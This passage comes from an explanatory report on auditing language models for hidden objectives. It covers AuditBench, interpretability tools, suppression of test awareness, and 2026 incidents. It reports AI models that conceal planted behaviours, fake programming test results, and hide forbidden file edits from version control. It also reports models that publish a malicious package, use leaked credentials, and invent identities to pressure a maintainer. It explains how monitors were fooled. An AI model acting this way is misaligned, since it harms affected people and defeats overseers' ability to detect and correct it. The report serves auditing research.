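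An SAE can also depend on the same data as the search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a later project in which AI agents could audit this model successfully with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text without the documents about biases. A company could train an SAE on its own data, but this would help only if the cause of the problem appears there often enough for the SAE to have an entry for it.

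### AuditBench

Auditing one model with a planted behaviour cannot show which tools work in general, and a human team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent as the investigator. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are conspicuous, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

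The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess it. They taught the behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then used an automated system to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite these replies to reveal nothing. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten replies. For the other half, they also penalised the original confessions, and these models confessed less often.

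The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

Three of the tools make the target model produce text it would not write in an ordinary chat. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. Each tool also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the results to the investigator. The table includes those six, one white-box tool and Petri, an AI agent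 that runs test conversations from a list of instructions.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These rates reflect a lenient standard, since the investigator gets ten guesses and only one has to be right. Many people would guess a behaviour such as flattery before asking the model anything.

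### Why scaffolding helped

The plain and scaffolded versions exploit the same weaknesses in the model, so the difference of about 17 to 23 percentage points comes from how the investigator used them. Haiku never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When Haiku had prefilling, it often forced the model to begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model made up for this by trying many different inputs every time.

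The best tool, scaffolded text completion, also suits one of the training methods unusually well. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can be expected to reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text, and the tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. A behaviour that arises by accident may have no documents describing it, in which case the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often the tool would find it.

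| Material used to train in the behaviour | Training against confession | Average over all tools | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 51.3% | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | Imitation and penalty | – | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Imitation | – | Less than 1 point | – |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalty | 22.2% | −3.8 points | – |

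On the models in the bottom row, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of planted model is most like a future frontier model, so an auditor who quotes a recall figure from such a benchmark should say which kind it came from.

Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16. If every audit had a 35.5% chance of success, five independent audits would have an 89% chance of finding the behaviour at least once. If the true chance were 1 in 16, they would have only a 28% chance. The auditor would also have up to 50 guesses to check.

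### When white-box tools helped

The white-box tools improved on chat only for models that were trained on documents and were taught not to confess through imitation alone. On these models, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. The strongest tools were activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prompts that had drawn confessions, each of which beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

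On the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. This was because entries for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each, so an auditor would not have needed SAEs.

The tools may also work less well in general than this example suggests, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed and tuned them on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. None of the 12 had the stronger training against confession. This might partly explain why the white-box tools did worse than chat on models with that training, although the training itself may have made those models harder to read.

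None of the white-box tools helped find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably contain little about a behaviour that depends on who is asking.

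### From evidence to a correct answer

An investigator can reach the wrong answer even when a tool displays the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is Haiku's failure to call text completion. Another is that interesting but irrelevant results lead the investigator to skip steps it would otherwise have taken.

Petri's summaries helped Haiku recognise a model that gave in to users even when they were wrong, raising successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. But for the model concerned with animal welfare, successful runs fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. An investigator that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as one that did not, and in half of its runs, it used questions on Petri's themes, such as self-preservation.

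Steering towards honesty did more harm because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have. The investigator saw a striking difference between the normal and steered replies and followed a false lead. An auditor who used this tool on an ordinary model might report a problem that did not exist.

Sometimes the investigator noticed the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed entries for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries described another model becoming steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

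A tool's score therefore measures the tool and the investigator together. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap might narrow as agents improve. They also had to filter the raw white-box outputs in several stages because these were too long and noisy for the agent. An auditor should test a new tool with the people or agents who will use it.

### NLA audits without the training data

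Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with the 52 biases because its hidden objective is a demanding test for NLAs. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the original game. They trained the NLA and an SAE on generic text that excluded the documents about biases.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, investigators with an NLA found the root cause in 12–15% of runs. Investigators without an NLA succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

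The result is an advance on the 2025 game, where the team without data failed, but the investigator using the NLA still missed the cause in at least 85% of runs. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the investigator found. It mainly helped connect those behaviours to a common cause.

To count as a success, a report had to show that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers added a rule giving credit when a report established this from the model's internals, because the grader from an earlier project had given such evidence too little credit. The rule is reasonable, but it suits a tool that puts internals into words. The researchers limited bias in the scoring by grading 22 reports by hand and finalising the rubric before applying it to all the runs.

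NLAs also helped investigators who could search all the training data. Surprisingly, investigators did better when they could search only the earliest part, which contained the documents about biases. Sonnet otherwise searched data from the later stages of training first, apparently treating those stages as the likely source of bad behaviour. With only the early data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA brought no benefit.

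### Comparing a model with its original

In Shone and Dunlap's study, comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar result by Minder and colleagues (2025), whose AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the models.

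Comparing a model with its original version works especially well for planted behaviours. If the last stage of training mostly taught the model to flatter, most of what changed will concern flattery. Training a commercial model changes many things at once, and the auditor would have to find the unwanted change among the intended ones. The black-box investigator in such a game also needs both versions if the game is to measure what access to the neurons contributes. Otherwise, part of the benefit may come from having the original model to compare with.

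### False alarms in auditing games

Investigators in these games know that there is something to find, while a real auditor has to decide whether a suspicious result is a false alarm. Measuring the false positive rate for the question "does this model have a hidden objective?" requires testing models that don't have one, but the four teams all examined a faulty model, and the 56 models all had a planted behaviour.

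A test of an audit should include clean models, which have no planted behaviour, to measure false positives. Suppose investigators report a hidden objective in 9 of 10 models that were given one and in 8 of 10 clean models. Their recall is 90%, but their reports are almost worthless because the investigators flag clean models nearly as often. The clean models should also be fine-tuned in a similar way on harmless material. Otherwise, the investigators might only be detecting fine-tuning.

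*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses controls of this kind. The method fine-tunes a restricted number of a model's parameters, which makes a hidden behaviour more apparent than it would be in a control. It distinguished models that differed only in whether they had the hidden behaviour, which prefilling and sampling from non-assistant roles could not do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B from the original Qwen3-14B. Further tests applied the method to unplanted hidden behaviours in open models, using control models or control behaviours for comparison. To use this method, an auditor must be able to fine-tune the model and have a particular behaviour in mind.

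### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Many planted behaviours are probably easier to find than those that arise without being planted. Fine-tuning for one narrow purpose changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, according to work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. It can also make the behaviour appear in unrelated contexts. Suppose a researcher trains a model to keep the word "gold" secret, and an auditor asks it about the weather. If an SAE or an oracle reports "gold" just before the reply begins, the word stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. A behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training might leave no such anomaly.

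*Activation Oracles* reports the best results so far on three of four auditing tasks that involved uncovering secrets or misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. These results are impressive, but they come from the kind of model where a search for out-of-place concepts works.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers train the models to resist confessing, whereas a commercial model might have a bad habit that it openly displays or would describe if asked. Even in AuditBench, chat alone was enough to reliably identify flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models did these things in ordinary replies. But a capable model with a reason to hide a motive might hide it better than any of these models, or in ways that current training methods don't imitate.

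We don't know which of these effects is larger, and the answer probably varies between behaviours. The AuditBench results show that the method of planting a behaviour can matter as much as the auditing tool. It would be a mistake to apply a success rate from one game to a model with a different training history.

### Predicting behaviour nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from models in ordinary use instead of planting it. They asked whether interpretability tools helped an investigator predict what would change that behaviour. Some of the four researchers had developed activation oracles and NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

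They first ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampled 30 replies to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out surprising behaviour and then edited the prompts to see what affected it. For example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function that, given 10 and 2, returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 replies. The error apparently came from the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When Claude renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error.

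Each edit provides a prediction question with a measured answer. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original exchange and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because each came from a hypothesis that the investigator had thought worth testing.

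Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus 4.8, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The predictors made some use of the tools. Some outputs revealed something useful, such as an association that the model had memorised, but others offset these gains because they were misleading or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% had an NLA description that explicitly gave one as the cause of the other.

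Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted secret appears as a concept with no source in the prompt, whereas the cause of Gemma's error was in the prompt. Any list of active concepts would include "maximum" and "minimum" whether or not they had caused the error, so finding them on the list shows that they were present but not that they were the cause.

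The same researchers also question the defence that unreliable tools are still useful for suggesting hypotheses. They took four published cases in which NLAs had helped to explain a behaviour, including Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian to English prompts. In each case, an Opus model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the evidence that NLAs are needed, although the descriptions may have been more helpful because they were written after the cause was known. A stronger test would use behaviours that nobody had explained yet.

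The prediction test may have left little for a tool to add, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than the two target models and may have understood most of what could be understood from the transcript. The rules also excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The findings therefore apply to tools that only read activations.

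Questions with known answers may also not be the ones auditors need a tool for. Anyone who can run Gemma can edit the prompt and see what happens, so nobody needs an NLA to explain its mistake. Auditors want interpretability tools for questions that no clean edit to the prompt would settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately recognised a test. A tool might conceivably do better on those questions than on the ones we can check, but an auditor who relies on it for them needs some evidence that it does.

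## Audits of frontier models before release and after incidents

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic needed to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than earlier models in safety tests, but it also wrote more often that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic examined the model's activations to investigate this and published the results in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.

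### Suppressing the "test" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* first compares the finished model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to find the SAE entries whose activity grew most. In scenarios that tempt the model into blackmail, sabotage or fraud, these included entries labelled "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Activity changed little on ordinary documents. An entry for harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active, which suggests some real improvement.

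A second comparison used only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. The researchers exaggerated the difference between a new model and an old one:

amplified score = new + α(new − old).

With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5 gets an amplified score of 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner than Sonnet 4.5 did. In one example it recognised a test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned. The card describes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the test without saying so, although amplification can also bring out a tendency too weak to affect the ordinary model's behaviour.

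Neither comparison shows that recognition affected behaviour, so the researchers tried to suppress recognition. They chose 14 directions: ten SAE entries and four differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted each direction from the activations at every token and reran the tests. The main test used honeypots, scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave without apparent risk.

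| Test | Mentions a test, unaltered | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, one direction suppressed | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE entries at the same strength. Mentions of tests fell by less, and the model never misbehaved. If the researchers tested each random entry on all 100 honeypots, that is no misaligned replies in 1,000, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the largest effects, 8 or 9 misaligned replies in 100. A single misaligned reply in 100 is much weaker evidence. The control also suits the SAE entries better than the directions from paired prompts, which the researchers did not scale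 to a common length.

The 9% comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at strengths the researchers tuned by hand to get large effects without garbled text, so it does not measure how much misbehaviour test recognition normally prevents. To test the signal at its natural strength, they took 1,000 replies from the early snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, four of the SAE entries predicted misaligned replies only slightly better than chance.

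Suppression may also have damaged the model's judgement. In one honeypot, the unaltered model refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct and did not mention a test. With a "testing" direction suppressed, it deleted the evidence without discussing whether it should. The intervention might have removed an unstated suspicion that this was a test, or it might have made the model reason less well. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing either of two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour by more than suppressing random entries did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims.

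Anthropic concluded that test recognition accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. It treated the rest as genuine because the model never did worse than Sonnet 4, even with the signal suppressed. The comparison put Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage in one respect, since Sonnet 4 kept whatever benefit it got from recognising tests. But the suppression may have been incomplete. In the early snapshot, mentions of tests fell to zero for almost every direction, and some directions then raised misalignment on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate. The card attributes the finished model's better results to later training that improved it in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. The finished model's recognition might also have been harder to suppress.

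The finding qualified but did not overturn the card's overall judgement that Sonnet 4.5 is "very likely" one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. The card also recommends using more realistic tests and making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

Concern that a model may recognise tests without saying so had a more direct effect on the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaves out the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Anthropic gives its reason in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Haiku had often written that these scenarios were tests, and they were so alike that Anthropic expected it to recognise them even when it did not say so. In that passage, Anthropic bases this expectation on what Haiku wrote and reports no measurement of its activations.

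### System cards in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a restricted group of organisations. In the system card, Anthropic reported large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to hugobowne's summary of the card in *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find which of its entries mattered to an output, much as OpenAI had done for misaligned completions.

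In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control system so the edits would not appear in the history. Huang's commentary on the card quotes its finding that SAE entries for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

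This evidence adds less than the labels suggest, because the model was visibly hiding something, and a model that represents its own actions would activate entries about hiding. An auditor would learn more from the entries if they had become active before the cover-up began, or in transcripts with no other sign of one.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the rate was highest in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as resistance to shutdown and highly autonomous work. As with the NLA readings of Claude Opus 4.6, the pattern across scenarios is probably more reliable than the percentage. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when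 it's breaking the rules* notes that Mythos Preview appears to recognise tests even more often than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to hugobowne in *Overview*, so these findings do not seem to have determined who could use it. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but admitted errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes more broadly that developers should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring, and less on pre-release tests, than they do now.

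In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published the same month, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. In that card, Anthropic also ranked Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and only slightly behind that of Mythos Preview.

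The Mythos 5 card therefore identified the right kind of fault but not its severity. Activations can show that a model represents an action as wrong without showing how far the model will go. After the model attacked real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audit had not indicated misalignment this serious.

Behavioural evidence appears to have mattered more in choosing which version of Mythos 5 to release, since Anthropic's account of the choice mentions no internal measurements. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with impossible tasks that rewarded giving up and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

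### What activations added after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three security exercises, and in September it added a fourth case and a longer assessment. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. One of the fifteen outside systems that installed the package leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

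Anthropic at first accepted that explanation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. By then its researchers had compared four kinds of evidence: the written reasoning, answers to questions inserted partway through the transcripts, reruns from edited transcripts, and activations. The table separates the activation evidence from the rest. A dash means the assessment reports no evidence of that kind.

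| Question | Written reasoning, questions and reruns | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Could Mythos 5 tell that the systems were real? | Yes. Separate copies judged 79% of the incident's tool outputs to come from real systems, but its own reasoning did so in about 1% of actions | – |
| Would knowing have stopped it? | Usually, but only if the evidence was unambiguous | – |
| Did it privately doubt the simulation? | Open. Its answers contradicted each other | Weak signs that it did |
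| Did an internal research model rationalise its decision to continue? | It at least partly admitted bias every time the researchers asked | Weak signs that it did |
| Did Claude Opus 4.7 know that its target was real? | Yes. It wrote as much, but assumed that it had permission | – |

The researchers got their clearest answers from reruns. When they added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, the share of runs in which the model stated that the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

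To study activations, the researchers used an NLA and a template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not.

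Those 44 cases, or 19%, are hard to interpret because the systems were in fact real. The NLA's descriptions could reflect the surrounding details, whatever Mythos 5 believed. One description said that a real Stripe checkout page had loaded, which might mean only that the payment page worked. A useful control would run the same NLA on exercises where the internet was simulated and the model's output identified it as simulated. If "real" appeared in the descriptions for 15% of those actions, the 19% would be weak evidence that Mythos 5 believed the systems were real.

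The signs of rationalisation are weaker still. In 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly described the model as justifying its decision to continue. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may simply be accurate, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would stop if the target were real, but carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped. If that comparison used only the 15 other answers to the same question, a true rate of 5% would produce no signal about half the time.

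Anthropic calls the activation evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own, and says it generally puts the most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, so it is unclear which activation would settle whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation.

The assessment gives a more practical reason to look beyond the written reasoning. A monitor that read the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was left out. Anthropic's probe classifiers for cyber misuse flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main transcripts, but they cannot run during security exercises because they would flag the exercises.

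### The UK AISI test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had left internet access on deliberately. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

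AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23, and AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs that affected real people or organisations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test, and after acknowledging that it could cause harm.

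These results show that the model would often have continued even if it had represented the facts correctly. They don't establish what it represented during the original run, when nobody had stated the facts so plainly. Answering that part of AISI's August question requires evidence from the original activations, or at least from a faithful replay of them.

The two organisations also disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of the evaluation. A suppression test like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help to decide between them. If removing the "test" signal from a newer model raised its attack rate and removing random directions did not, the model's recognition of the test would explain at least part of the improvement.

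Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a honeypot, but in Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercises, models took severely harmful actions only after stating that some part of the scenario was fake. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Suppressing the signal of test recognition in that setting might make a model more careful, so an auditor cannot assume that recognising a test always hides bad behaviour.

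### Who can check

All the activation results in this section come from Anthropic's examinations of its own models. Outside investigators have usually had less access. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance, that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and that they could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not rerun edited transcripts, the method that gave Anthropic its clearest answers.

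The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting either. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a term it limits to incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

Anthropic has given METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, broader terms for its investigation of the four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of the access does not mention weights or activations, so it is unclear whether METR could repeat the NLA analysis or add the missing controls.

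Pre-release checks by outsiders also depend on the developer's cooperation. AISI has tested the alignment of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 in simulations where they worked as research assistants at an AI company. But according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI therefore could not check the claimed improvement over Mythos 5 before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the incidents.

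OpenAI's work on misaligned completions and Google DeepMind's tests of misuse probes for Gemini help auditors judge the tools, but neither was a pre-release audit of a particular model.

An outside auditor may also need internal access to verify the evidence a company supplies. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internals was decisive for detecting the substitution, and early hidden layers helped most. The models were tiny, but an auditor working only from supplied transcripts faces the same kind of problem. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who would have extensive access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who would have less access but more independence.

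### What a published audit should state

Existing proposals concentrate on access. Goyal and colleagues describe "audit cards", which record the level and type of access an audit involved, and a classification of access that also covers training data, safety information and the time allowed. An audit that relies on activations needs to report more than this:

- **Layers:** the snapshot of the model, the layers and token positions that the auditor read, and how the auditor chose them.
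- **Data:** the number and source of the transcripts, and which ones the auditor used to build or tune the tool and which to test it.
- **Controls:** what the same tool finds in comparable harmless cases. For an intervention, also its strength and the effect of random directions of equal length.
- **Error rates:** recall on known cases and the false positive rate at the threshold used, with the counts behind both. If there are no known cases, the audit should say so.
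- **Access:** who carried out the work and for how long, whether they could query the model and read or change its activations, which questions were out of bounds, and who could redact the report.

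## Judging an audit that finds nothing

An audit that finds nothing is the hardest kind to judge, even if it is fully documented. Although one convincing case is enough to show that a model deceives people, no number of honest replies can show that it never will, so an auditor who reports no deception is making a claim about replies that nobody examined. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) lists proving the absence of deception among the basic difficulties of interpretability, along with the lack of a ground truth for checking a tool's readings.

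### Gaps in coverage

A search of activations can miss a behaviour for several unrelated reasons, and more data would help with only some of them.

An audit may find nothing because the auditor never ran the model on an input that triggers the behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. White-box access doesn't remove this limit, because activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers began to reverse-engineer transformers partly because models do new and harmful things in unexpected situations, including some unlike their training data. A neuron description that fits ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

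The auditor may have read the wrong part of the network. A reply of 4,000 tokens in a model with 50 layers has 200,000 combinations of layer and token. The NLA method for measuring test recognition would read 50 of them, all at one layer. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so these readings also provide information about other layers. But one planted motive appeared in an NLA's output at one layer and not at another.

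A tool may also discard part of an activation that the auditor does read. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports no sign that such errors are going away. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large fraction of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The size of the unexplained part doesn't indicate the risk of missing something dangerous, because a dangerous concept could account for very little of the variance or lie entirely in the explained part.

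An audit may find nothing because nobody thought to look for the relevant concept. A probe trained on false statements would probably not flag a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true ones. SAEs and NLAs don't need a list of concepts in advance, but somebody still has to notice that an SAE entry or an NLA description matters. In AuditBench, the investigator sometimes had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

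A model might assemble harmful behaviour from parts that each look harmless, like the neurons for pointed objects and socks in Nanda's example, which Hindustan Times reported. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair per second would take about 16,000 years. Attribution graphs can show which combinations matter for one output, but only on the prompts that somebody traces.

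### What a run of clean samples shows

If an auditor can estimate how often a tool misses the behaviour, a clean result puts a limit on how common the behaviour is. Let p be the share of replies that show the behaviour, s the tool's recall and n the number of replies examined. Each reply has a chance of sp of producing a hit, so the chance of no hits at all is

(1 − sp)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any larger p would make a clean result even less likely. When sp is small, (1 − sp)ⁿ is close to e^(−spn), and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so

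p ≤ 3 / (s·n), approximately.

With 10,000 clean replies and a recall of 60%, the bound is 3 / 6,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, 10 million calls to the model could contain up to 5,000 cases. The table gives the bound for other audits.

| Clean replies examined | Cases still possible in 10 million calls, at 100% recall | At 60% recall | At 15% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
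| 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 50 | 200 |

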